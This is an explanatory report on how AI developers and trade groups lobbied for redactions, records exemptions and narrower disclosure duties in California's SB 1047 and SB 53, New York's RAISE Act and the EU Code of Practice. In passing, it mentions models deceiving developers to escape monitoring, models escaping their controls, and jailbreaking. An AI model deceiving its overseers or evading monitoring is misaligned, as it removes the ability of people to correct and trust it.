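# Industry lobbying for confidentiality exemptions in AI legislation, 2024 to 2026

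## What AI laws make developers disclose, and how a law can keep it secret

Since 2024, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have written rules that require AI companies to disclose how they manage the most severe risks of their models, such as help with a biological weapon, a large automated cyberattack or the loss of human control over a system. The rules cover few companies. California's apply to frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and impose heavier duties only on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The experts who drafted the European rules assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text.

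Much of what AI developers know about their models' risks would interest competitors and thieves, so developers and their trade associations have asked for confidentiality exemptions, which are provisions that let a developer or an agency withhold information that a law would otherwise make public. Their requests concern four texts: SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024; the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act; SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025; and New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025 and which the legislature rewrote in early 2026.

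### The documents and their readers

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous, the resulting safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the protection of unreleased models from theft. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample plan for an imaginary developer, has sections on monitoring after release, independent assessors and the division of responsibility for risk.

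A model report covers one model and comes out around its release. In California it summarizes the risk assessments and their results, and developers may include it in the "system card", a technical document that many already publish. The European version is more detailed. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires an account of how the developer ran and scored its tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that a reader can interpret the results independently.

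Incident reports cover things that have gone wrong, such as a model deceiving its developer, outside any test, to escape monitoring. An internal-use assessment covers catastrophic risk from models the developer uses inside the company, perhaps long before any release. An audit report gives an outsider's judgment of whether the developer followed the rules and its own framework.

| Document | Readers under SB 53 | Readers under the EU Code |
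|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public, with redactions | The EU AI Office in full; the public in summary, where necessary |
| Model report | The public, in summaries and with redactions | The EU AI Office in full, national security law permitting; the public in summary, where necessary |
| Incident report | California's Office of Emergency Services | The EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
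| Internal-use assessment | The Office of Emergency Services, in summary | No separate document |
| Audit report | No duty to commission one | The EU AI Office receives available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers, within confidentiality limits |

Information published for researchers and journalists also reaches rival companies and foreign intelligence services. A regulator can keep the information confidential, but it needs staff who understand it. Outside evaluators may get more access to the model than the public or a regulator does, but on the developer's terms. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, both tested a pre-release version of an Anthropic model in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), such evaluators may publish independently, but only after the company has reviewed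 and possibly redacted the text.

### Trade secrets and security secrets

US federal law, in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) for its chapter on trade secrets, protects business, scientific and technical information if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*, jurors decide whether the information is actually secret, whether the owner protected it, and whether its value comes from the secrecy. California's statute, quoted in Lowe Law's *Misappropriation of Trade Secrets in California*, and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive set nearly the same conditions. The directive's opening chapter, *Subject matter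 and scope*, requires secrecy, commercial value that results from it, and reasonable steps to preserve it.

Under these definitions, a developer decides for itself that something is a trade secret, without registering it or getting an official's approval, and the claim holds until somebody contests it. The public's interest in knowing is not part of the definitions. The result of a failed safety test could qualify, since a rival would save money by learning which safeguard did not work. Information permanently stops being a trade secret once it is published, which helps explain why companies put so much effort into the wording of a disclosure law before it passes.

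Trade-secret status does not by itself override a duty to disclose. The EU directive on trade secrets does not change rules that require companies to reveal them, to the public or to authorities, for reasons of public interest. It also protects people who expose wrongdoing in the general public interest, as EUR-Lex's *EU rules on protecting trade secrets* explains. In California, the trade-secret statute does not affect what agencies release under the state's Public Records Act, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. A developer might still have other grounds for keeping a particular filing confidential, but to be certain in advance, it needs an exemption in the AI law itself.

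Security is a separate ground for secrecy, and it can cover facts with no commercial value. For example, details of a known gap in the filter that stops a model from answering questions about pathogens would be of little use to a competitor but very useful to an attacker. The expert group that Newsom convened after his 2024 veto said developers can publish general details about risks but should first report specific vulnerabilities to those who can fix them. When the California Legislature exempted certain reports from public-records requests in SB 53, the only reasons it gave were public safety and incident response, although the law elsewhere allows redactions to protect trade secrets. In practice the two grounds overlap, and an outsider often cannot tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company.

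### Ways a text can limit disclosure

Suppose a developer keeps an internal page on how it protects its model weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. For most purposes, anyone who copies the weights has the model. The page records that 40 employees have access to the weights, that every copy needs two approvals, and that a cap on outgoing network traffic would make stealing them take several weeks. It also records that in March a security firm hired to attempt a break-in got around the cap through a backup server, and that the gap is still open.

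A redaction clause lets the developer black out parts of this page before publishing it. The developer would probably remove the headcount and the March test, but might leave the rule about two approvals. If the clause comes with a justification duty, the developer must also state what kind of information it removed and why. For example, it might say that it withheld the results of a break-in test for cybersecurity reasons. A journalist could then ask about the test, which a black bar alone would not have revealed.

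A law that allows redactions can still give government officials access to the full text. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general request unredacted copies. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, gave the state's attorney general the same access, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

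A public-records exemption lets an agency receive an unredacted document while the public sees none of it. Citizens can ordinarily use freedom-of-information law to request documents that an agency holds, but the exemption blocks those requests. If the document reveals a problem with a backup server, for example, the agency can press for a repair, but everyone else has to trust that it did. Whether that trust is justified depends on the agency's staff. The chairs who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter were openly worried about staffing, and in July 2025 they urged the European Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to pay technical experts well above normal government rates.

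A summary replaces the original page with the developer's own account of it. It might read: "We restrict access to model weights, require multiple approvals for copying and commission independent security tests." All of that is true, but the summary leaves out the backup server and doesn't show that anything is missing. SB 53 limits this somewhat by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it exempts statements that the developer made reasonably and in good faith.

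Drafters can also word the disclosure requirement more loosely. SB 53 requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" a list of subjects, including the security of weights. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the rewritten RAISE Act, requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same subjects. A paragraph about a commitment to layered defences might satisfy SB 53's wording, but the New York wording would at least give an official grounds to ask for the two approvals and the traffic cap. How much this difference matters will depend on enforcement.

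Deleting a duty from a bill goes further than keeping information secret, because the information may then never exist. Earlier versions of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not, so a developer may never hire an outside auditor who would have found a problem. Narrowing a definition has a similar effect. SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If nobody is hurt, the theft alone does not oblige the developer to report anything to the state. The EU Code, by contrast, calls for developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved.

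An engineer who knows that the gap is still open could tell someone, and a law can expand or limit whom it protects from retaliation and whom they may tell. SB 53's special protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. These protections do not cover disclosures to newspapers. They also do not cover the security firm's testers, because legislators removed contractors from the bill in September 2025.

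Most texts use several of these methods at once, for different documents. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of secrecy, because a developer with a vague disclosure duty and permission to summarise has very little left to redact.

### The actors

The main developers in these disputes include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. They have not always agreed. Anthropic, for example, publicly supported SB 53.

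Three trade groups took a formal position of "oppose unless amended" on SB 53, meaning they would drop their opposition if legislators made specified changes. They were the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which lobbies for businesses of every kind in the state; TechNet, a national association of technology companies and their executives; and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents internet, computing and communications firms. Chamber of Progress, a policy group with technology-industry backing, opposed the bill outright.

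"Sponsor" means different things in California and New York. In California it often refers to an outside organisation that promotes a bill, and SB 53 had three: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Senator Scott Wiener, the legislator who carried both SB 53 and SB 1047, is called their author. In New York the sponsors are the legislators themselves. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) names the RAISE Act's sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores.

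The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives the documents under the Code and oversees the companies that sign it. Independent experts appointed by the Commission as chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter.

### Inferring influence from drafts

An outsider needs several documents to judge whether a request changed a law: the dated request, the drafts from before and after it and, ideally, an explanation from someone involved in the drafting. The request must be specific and must predate the change. Almost any amendment could match a request for "stronger protection of innovation", but few would match a proposal to move one named document from a public website to a confidential filing. The evidence is stronger if the new draft also uses wording from the request.

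Both SB 53's drafters and industry groups came close to admitting that industry objections changed the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators, lists changes that the drafters made "to address opposition concerns", including removing audits and moving internal-use assessments out of public view. The same analysis reprints a joint letter in which CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet expressed appreciation for amendments to the level of detail in safety frameworks.

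Failed requests should be counted too, because counting only the successful ones would overstate the industry's influence. In that letter, the three groups also argued that a duty to justify redactions was less effective than never requiring developers to disclose trade secrets or security information, but the signed law kept the duty.

Even good evidence of this sort is far from proof. The legislators behind SB 53 needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed its predecessor, and they might have narrowed the bill to win his approval even if industry had sent no letters. They may also have found the security argument convincing. "Opposition concerns" is a staff member's phrase for the demands of several organisations, and it does not identify who asked for what. A trade association's letter seldom shows which of its members cared about which paragraph.

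Conversations between lobbyists and legislative staff usually leave no public record, so it is hard to tell which changes to a bill were concessions. Drafters may have already planned a change that looks like one, and lobbyists may have won a real one without writing a letter. The EU record offers less evidence on this than California's. In the statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the Code's chairs acknowledge "difficult trade-offs" and several rounds of feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, but they don't connect any passage to any company. In New York, much of the rewritten RAISE Act repeats California's SB 53 word for word, so a phrase that lobbyists won in California could have entered the New York act without anyone there asking for it.

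## SB 1047 in 2024: from confidential filing to redacted publication

Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. *Bill Texts* (2024), a list of the bill's versions from the tracking service LegiScan, shows ten amended texts after that date, the last two from 19 and 22 August. The enrolled text, the final version that goes to the governor, followed on 3 September. Until July the legislature repeatedly changed the definitions, thresholds and duties but kept the basic disclosure arrangement, in which developers would send their documents to a new state office and the office would tell the public a little of what it had learned. Legislators replaced that arrangement in August.

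### Filing with the Frontier Model Division

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), or SB 1047, required a developer that could not rule out dangerous capabilities before training to give a copy of its safety framework to a new office, the Frontier Model Division. The bill calls this framework a "safety and security protocol". It had to describe the developer's tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, and the developer had to send the Division an updated copy within 10 business days of any change. Each year the developer also had to certify which dangerous capabilities the model had or might have, and to assess the risk that following the framework would not be enough to prevent harm. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of model weights.

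Under the version of the bill before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in June 2024, developers would have sent these documents to the state, and the public would have received none of them directly. The Division had to publish only anonymised incident reports and summarised findings from the annual certifications. Committee staff nonetheless presented the bill, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), as a way to strengthen AI companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks with the world.

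Audit reports were a late addition to the required filings. The February bill mentioned audits only as one way to ensure that staff followed the framework. In June the committee proposed that developers obtain a certificate from an accredited auditor, starting in 2028. The 3 July text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), replaced the certificate with a full audit report, which the developer would attach to its yearly certification. The Division would have received these reports no earlier than 2028.

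These filings had no special legal protection. The California Legislature's February, 5 June and July texts of the bill contain no redaction clause or public-records exemption. California's constitution requires a statute that limits access to official records to include findings that explain why, and the July text has none. The February text provided for confidentiality only in the "confidential fora" that the Division was to set up, where developers could exchange risk-management practices without breaking antitrust law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, still lists these forums among the Division's tasks, but legislators had dropped them by 5 June.

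The filings were therefore confidential only in that nobody had to publish them. A journalist could have requested a developer's framework from the Division under the Public Records Act. The Division might have refused, because the act's general exemptions could cover some of the contents, but the developer would have had to rely on how the agency, and possibly a judge, interpreted those exemptions. This was a real risk for developers whose frameworks described tests in enough detail to replicate them.

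### Who asked for secrecy, and who did not

Eight trade associations, including CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA (2024), wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 26 March to oppose SB 1047, but they did not mention trade secrets or ask for any protection of the filings. They criticized the bill's vague definitions, its penalties, the criminal liability for false certifications and the "ambiguous and ambitious purview" of the Division. They called the incident-reporting rules unreasonable because developers of open-source models cannot monitor every later use. They also cited President Biden's 2023 executive order as part of the federal work that California should not duplicate. That order required developers of the riskiest models to share safety test results with the federal government, so the associations apparently did not object to giving such results to a government.

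On 23 August, after the bill had changed, the same coalition opposed it again in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, a one-sided flyer of the sort lobbyists hand to legislators before a vote. The *Floor Alert* mentions privacy only for cloud-computing customers, whose identities the bill required data-centre operators to collect. CalChamber still complained mainly about liability, and did not object to the new duty to publish frameworks or to the limits on redaction.

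Meta's letter to lawmakers is harder to classify. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2024) quotes one sentence from it, in which Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, warned about harm to open-source models, reliance on standards that do not exist, and fragmented regulation. Those were common themes that summer, and none concerns secrecy.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, made the confidentiality argument directly in a letter to Wiener on 2 August, replying to one of his. In a passage about audits, the firm complained that the bill did nothing to protect the "highly confidential and potentially privileged information" in developers' reports. Competitors or bad actors could obtain it, the firm wrote, through "a simple California Public Records Act request". The word "simple" overstates how easy this would be, given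 the general exemptions, but the firm was right that the bill contained no protection of its own. Confidentiality was hardly central to the firm's opposition, however. It is not among the seven objections listed at the start of the letter, which cover matters such as startups, criminal penalties and open-source models.

Anthropic (2024) proposed a different approach in a "support if amended" letter, which its state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, sent to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July. The letter promised the company's support if legislators made all of its proposed changes. Dempsey argued that safety practice was too new for the state to prescribe. He wanted the law to require developers to have a safety framework but let them decide its contents. The law would punish developers for dishonesty about the framework and hold a poor one against them if a catastrophe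 followed. This would leave a specialist regulator with little to do, so the company asked legislators to abolish the Division.

The request about publication followed from this and appears later in the letter, among what the company called minor changes. Developers would publish the framework, "redacted as appropriate", and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing it and various other documents with the Division. The company did not propose in the letter that any official routinely see the unredacted copy.

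Anthropic already had a public framework, and it noted in the letter that 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul two months earlier to publish theirs. Publishing a document whose contents it chose was less of an imposition than giving a regulator access to the full text and the power to issue guidance. This explains how the company could ask for more public disclosure and less state access in the same sentence, but it doesn't make the argument about immature standards wrong.

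The company raised secrecy explicitly in the letter's passage on whistleblowers. The July text protected employees who told the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner about a breach of the bill's safety duties, or about an unreasonable risk of critical harm even where nobody had broken a law. The company warned that such broad wording could lead to spurious whistleblowing that "leaks IP" (intellectual property), and wanted to protect only reports about false statements or failures to follow the framework. It also wanted to remove every whistleblower duty for contractors and subcontractors, which it thought could range from data labellers to food vendors. It asked for 15 days to report an incident, arguing that a 72-hour deadline would distract the people handling the incident.

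### The August amendments beside the requests

Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August, about three weeks after that letter. The table compares the requests that affect disclosure with the last version of the bill before those requests and the enrolled version, which the legislature passed at the end of August.

| Request of 23 July | Text of 3 July | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a redacted framework and keep a copy for five years, in place of filing | Full copy to the Division; no publication | Redacted copy published; full copy kept while the model is available plus five years; attorney general may see it |
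| Abolish the Division | Division receives, reviews and summarises filings | Division abolished; some of its powers go to the Government Operations Agency |
| Expect less exact and reproducible accounts of tests | Replicable test procedure in the framework, before training | General procedure in the framework; replicable record of tests before release, kept by the developer |
| Protect whistleblowers only on false statements and breaches of the framework | Protection for reports on any breach of the safety duties, or on unreasonable risk | Nearly the same scope |
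| Remove whistleblower duties for contractors | Contractors must not retaliate, and must run their own reporting process and give notices | Contractors must not retaliate; the developer runs the process for their staff and gives the notices |
| Allow 15 days for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Remove references to perjury | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with no perjury clause |

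The publication rule is the best evidence that the letter changed the bill. Before the letter, the bill did not require developers to publish a framework, allow redactions or set how long a developer had to keep its framework. Afterwards it did all three, including setting the five-year period. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that Wiener had accepted some of Anthropic's suggestions, though its examples concern enforcement and perjury.

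The end of the Division is weaker evidence, because so many people wanted it. The trade associations had objected to the Division since March, and Andreessen Horowitz complained that it would have unchecked discretion over which models the law covered. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, attributed the removal to unnamed stakeholders who worried about institutional overhead. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so he was well placed to know. But he was also trying to win votes for the amended bill, and had reason to describe the changes as sensible responses to reasonable people. He presented the new publication duty as a consequence of the Division's removal, because developers would have no office to send the documents to and would release them publicly instead.

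The company got much less on whistleblowers, but legislators did respond to the problem it had named. Under the July text, an employee with reasonable cause to suspect a breach could take "information" to the state, even if the information had nothing to do with the suspicion. The enrolled text protects the disclosure only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information itself indicates a breach or an unreasonable risk. An engineer worried about a missed safety test could no longer claim this protection for handing over an unrelated training method.

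Secrets could also have become public through whistleblower complaints. Whistleblowers would go to state officials, not newspapers, but since February the bill had allowed the attorney general to release a complaint if that served the public interest. Calvin listed public release among the August changes, but only the limit on it was new. Officials who released a complaint now had to redact anything confidential or exempt under the Public Records Act, and anything likely to pose an unreasonable risk to public safety.

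SB 1047 still gave whistleblower protection to contractors who worked on assessing or managing critical risks, a group that legislators left out of SB 53 a year later. Companies that supplied contractors no longer needed their own reporting systems. This change met part of the complaint about food vendors while keeping protection for outside safety testers.

### What the enrolled text let developers withhold

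Under the California Legislature's enrolled text, a developer had to "conspicuously publish" its framework and send the same redacted copy to the attorney general. It could redact a passage only where this was reasonably necessary to protect one of the following:

- public safety;
- trade secrets, as California's Civil Code defines them;
- confidential information under state and federal law.

These grounds are broad but narrower than "redacted as appropriate", which would have left the choice largely to the developer. An official or a judge can apply the "reasonably necessary" test to a particular redaction. However, the text did not require developers to justify their redactions, so a reader could not have told which ground a developer was relying on.

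The developer had to give the attorney general access to the unredacted framework and the unredacted audit report "upon request". This requirement was the main addition to what Anthropic had proposed. The state kept a right to the full text but would no longer receive it routinely.

Along with that right, the bill exempted both documents from the Public Records Act once a developer had disclosed them to the attorney general. In the findings that the constitution requires, the legislature openly cited commercial secrecy as well as security, explaining that the unredacted versions might contain "corporate proprietary information" or information that could threaten public safety.

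The exemption entered the bill between the 3 July text and the enrolled version, and Calvin did not list it in his overview of the 15 August changes. It addresses the complaint about records requests that Andreessen Horowitz had made on 2 August, and the timing means the firm could have influenced it. A simpler explanation is that the exemption closed a gap in the bill. Once developers could redact a document and an official could hold the full version, a records request to that official could have exposed everything redacted. Any careful drafter would have prevented this, even without a letter from an investor. Anthropic had not needed to ask for an exemption because, under its proposal, no official would routinely have held an unredacted copy.

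The exemption covered frameworks and audit reports but not incident reports or the annual statements of compliance, in which developers had to assess the critical harms their models might cause and the risk that their safeguards would fail. The ordinary rules of the Public Records Act would have applied to those documents, leaving it uncertain whether the public could obtain them.

Auditors were supposed to check the redactions. From 1 January 2026, two years earlier than in the July text, every covered developer would have had to hire an independent auditor each year and give that auditor access to unredacted material as necessary. Calvin wrote that auditing would "help ensure that companies use redactions appropriately". The enrolled text does not separately instruct auditors to check redactions, but it requires them to assess compliance with the whole section on developers' duties. That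 section includes the limits on redaction, so a thorough auditor would have had to compare the public framework with the full one.

The check had some weaknesses. The developer chose and paid the auditor. Binding rules for audits were not due until January 2027, a year after the first audits. The developer would also redact the audit report before publishing it, on the same three grounds. If an auditor wrote that a developer had hidden a failed test without good reason, and described the test to prove it, the developer could try to redact that description too. The attorney general could still ask for the full report, and an auditor who knowingly lied in one would face civil penalties.

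According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an explanation of the amended bill, courts could have fined developers for most violations only if these caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. An excessive redaction would rarely have done either. The attorney general could have sought a court order to reveal the redacted passage, but the developer would have risked little by redacting it. The legislature ended up with a weaker sanction on this point than Anthropic had proposed. The company had asked the state to focus its enforcement before any harm on a short list of failings, including failure to publish a framework.

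### What the public gained and the state gave up

The August amendments would have made both the framework and the audit report public. The audit report was the more valuable of the two, because several companies had already promised to publish frameworks, but none had to publish an outsider's list of its compliance failures. The enrolled text would have required companies to publish such a list every year, with redactions allowed. It would also have bound developers that had made only vague promises or none.

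When legislators abolished the Division, they also eliminated its duty to publish anonymised incident reports and its yearly summary of what developers had certified. Incident reports would now go to the attorney general, who had no obligation to publish anything about them. The enrolled text would have made it easier to compare two companies' plans, but harder to find out how often models had escaped their controls in a given year.

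The published framework would also have contained less than the one developers had to file in earlier versions of the bill, because amendments had reduced the testing requirements over several months. In the February and June versions, a developer that concluded after training that its model was safe enough to escape the heavier duties had to file the specific methodology and results of its tests. The June committee amendments removed both the exemption and the filing. The July version still required the framework to identify specific tests and the results that would count as reassuring, and to give enough detail for others to repeat the procedure. The enrolled version required it to identify only "a testing procedure". The developer would keep the replicable record of tests and results, which an auditor could examine. The public had no right to see that record, and the attorney general had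 no express right to it.

Even people who followed the bill closely could miss this. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered transparency the bill's main addition to existing law and expected outsiders to be able to examine and replicate the safety tests. Under the enrolled text, outsiders would have depended on what the developer chose to include in its framework and what remained in the audit report after redaction.

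Nobody had defended this change on grounds of confidentiality. Anthropic had argued that developers cannot describe all their tests reproducibly before a training run that lasts for months, and Calvin gave much the same reason for the amendment. That is a good reason to write the details down later, but it does not explain why the later record should stay with the company, which neither of them addressed. A practical amendment about timing therefore withheld more technical information than a redaction clause might have, with no visible redactions to show that anything was missing.

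The state lost more expertise than information. Under the July text, one office would have received every framework, certification and incident report, and later every audit report. It would have reviewed the certifications each year and advised the attorney general on possible violations. The enrolled text instead sent the documents to the attorney general, whose office enforces the law, and gave the Government Operations Agency the power to issue safety guidance and regulate audits. The agency would act under a board that grew from five members to nine and gained seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. Neither the agency nor the board had a right to see an unredacted framework.

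If the developer discussed earlier had described the gap in its cap on outgoing network traffic in its framework, the July text would have given that description to the Division's staff, who might have understood what it meant for the security of the model weights. It would also have let anyone seek the description through a records request, including someone trying to steal the weights. Under the enrolled text, the description would have been redacted from the framework published online. A lawyer in the attorney general's office could have asked what the redacted passage said, but would then have needed to find someone to explain it.

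The Division's competence was hypothetical, since it had no staff yet and would have depended on fees and legislative appropriations. Anthropic argued that the state bodies in the bill had no firsthand experience of building frontier models, which was true and would have remained true for some time. Still, an office that receives every company's full framework is more likely to learn by comparing them than an attorney general who must request each one and has many other cases.

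### Anthropic's verdict and the veto

Anthropic (2024) wrote again on 21 August, in a letter from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to Governor Newsom. He placed the amended bill "halfway" between the original and the version the company had suggested: "many of our amendments were adopted while many others were not". He wrote that the bill's benefits now likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. He listed the longer deadline for incident reports and the narrower whistleblower protections among the requests that legislators had not met. He also worried that the attorney general could still seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and that the new rules for auditors might turn into the prescriptive regulation the company had wanted to avoid.

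He did not object to the redaction grounds, the attorney general's access or the publication of audit reports. He described transparency about safety practices as having "very few downsides", and complained that the public and lawmakers could not verify whether companies followed their plans or what their tests had found. His "halfway" also fairly describes the disclosure rules. The company got the form of publication it had asked for and the removal of the Division, but it had to accept that the attorney general could read the full text and that an auditor's report would be public.

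The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to Tech Policy Press. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) attributed the veto to his concern about which models the bill covered. That concern resembles an objection the CCIA and CalChamber coalition had made since March, that a model's size is a poor measure of its danger. The firm did not cite confidentiality as a reason for the veto.

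## Early 2025: comment letters to Washington and to California's expert group

In the months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, developers made their arguments about disclosure to two bodies that were writing recommendations, not laws. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accepted comments on a planned AI Action Plan until 15 March 2025. Three days later, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, the experts Newsom had convened after the veto, published a draft report and invited comments.

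Washington received 8,755 comments but did not publish them at first, according to the law firm Mintz (2025), so the early debate relied on letters that their senders chose to release. The officials receiving the letters had made beating China a major priority and were dropping or reshaping the Biden administration's safety policies, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). The letters show which arguments companies expected to persuade these officials, and the same companies might have argued differently in Sacramento.

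### Three letters to the White House

The most direct request for secrecy is in Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), dated 13 March. Google asked the government to oppose mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets, let competitors copy products, or harm national security by giving adversaries a "roadmap" for jailbreaking models (tricking them into ignoring their safeguards) or getting around their other protections. It said the EU and others were contemplating overly broad requirements that offered "little public benefit".

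Google supported some publication. It suggested that governments encourage model cards and technical reports, which developers already published, to give relevant information to end users and the businesses that deploy models. Those readers mostly need to know how to use a model, but a researcher who wants to check a safety claim needs more information, and under a voluntary norm the developer decides whether to provide it.

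Read literally, Google's objection does not apply to a disclosure law that lets developers redact trade secrets and security details, so it might not have applied to the publication rule in SB 1047's final text. But Google also asked the administration to support federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state law, for "state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". Preemption would have removed a rule like SB 1047's no matter how much it let developers redact.

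Google also proposed that a developer work with its home government on narrow national security tests and that other countries accept the results, which it called "test once, run everywhere". Fortune (2025) described this as a norm under which only the home government would evaluate a company's models in depth. The arrangement would spare developers duplicate tests, as Google said, but it would also leave European officials relying on an American assessment of an American model.

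Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, proposed a voluntary exchange. Developers who took part would deal with a single federal office, which would learn about their models' risks and abilities. In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats, "strong protections for any company information shared", and relief from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as those in the vetoed SB 1047. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preempting state rules would take an act of Congress.

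That regulatory proposal would not require companies to publish anything. Developers could choose whether to share their test results with the federal government, and any results they shared would stay confidential.

Google and OpenAI also made different arguments about China. Google worried about what adversaries could learn from a disclosure, a risk that redaction can reduce. OpenAI's Lehane objected to compliance costs, arguing that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, so the laws would slow down only the Americans. That objection applies to any costly duty, including a duty to publish harmless information, so a redaction clause would not answer it.

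In its letter of 6 March, Anthropic (2025) treated theft as the main way adversaries would obtain valuable information. It asked the government to share threat intelligence with AI companies and to develop security standards for the computers that train and run models. It also wanted to preserve the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that had signed testing agreements with developers. The company thought that the law should eventually require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence of them emerged, but that the government first needed the capacity to produce and judge that evidence.

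In its public letter to the White House, Anthropic said that its newest model showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development. This is a useful example of disclosure because readers learn that the risk is growing, but not which questions the model answered or how to get past its safeguards. Google's argument about a roadmap for adversaries hardly applies to a statement like this.

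Several companies and industry groups told the White House that they preferred federal legislation to a patchwork of state laws, according to IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*. The new administration had already rolled back Biden's executive order, including its requirement to share test results. If Congress had preempted state laws without requiring disclosure itself, publication would have been voluntary.

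### What California's experts recommended

The Working Group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The report endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose what they know and independent people check it.

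The group said that policy should often prioritise disclosure to the public over disclosure to officials, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harm and governments have limited resources. It cited a 2024 index that scored 14 developers on how much they published. They averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for measures to reduce them. The group wanted more openness about both, and about testing before release and the security of unreleased model weights.

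The group wanted the public to know how much time and access a model's outside testers had, whether the developer paid them, and whether it restricted what they could disclose. Such restrictions matter because a confidentiality agreement can keep a finding out of a published evaluation without any visible redaction.

The group considered disclosure by developers insufficient because developers do not fully understand their models' risks. It therefore called independent assessment essential, and distinguished it from work by contractors, who have commercial ties to the developer. Thousands of outside researchers could look for problems that a small internal team would miss, but many hesitate because companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research. The group supported a "safe harbor" to protect good-faith researchers from account bans and lawsuits.

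In July 2025, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed an audit requirement for SB 53, citing the expert group's recommendations on third-party assessment, although the group had not prescribed yearly audits. Legislators removed the requirement in September. Some safety advocates had thought the group's March draft too mild and wanted tougher compliance rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel's Report* (2025).

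### General risks and concrete vulnerabilities

Bommasani and colleagues wrote that developers can publish general details about a risk without undermining security, especially if the same risk has already appeared in other models. They said developers should be careful with specific details about a concrete vulnerability and notify those who can fix it "prior to broader disclosure".

The developer in the earlier example, whose cap on outgoing network traffic fails at a backup server, could tell the public that it restricts access to its model weights and requires approval for copies. The group listed access controls among the practices that outsiders could not confirm at leading developers. The developer should repair the gap before describing it, because an open gap is a concrete vulnerability. After the repair, the security case for silence is much weaker. The group also warned that "security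 through obscurity", or relying on attackers not to know about a flaw, would not work for AI. California trade groups later cited this passage against SB 53, but it supports a delay in publishing vulnerabilities better than a permanent redaction.

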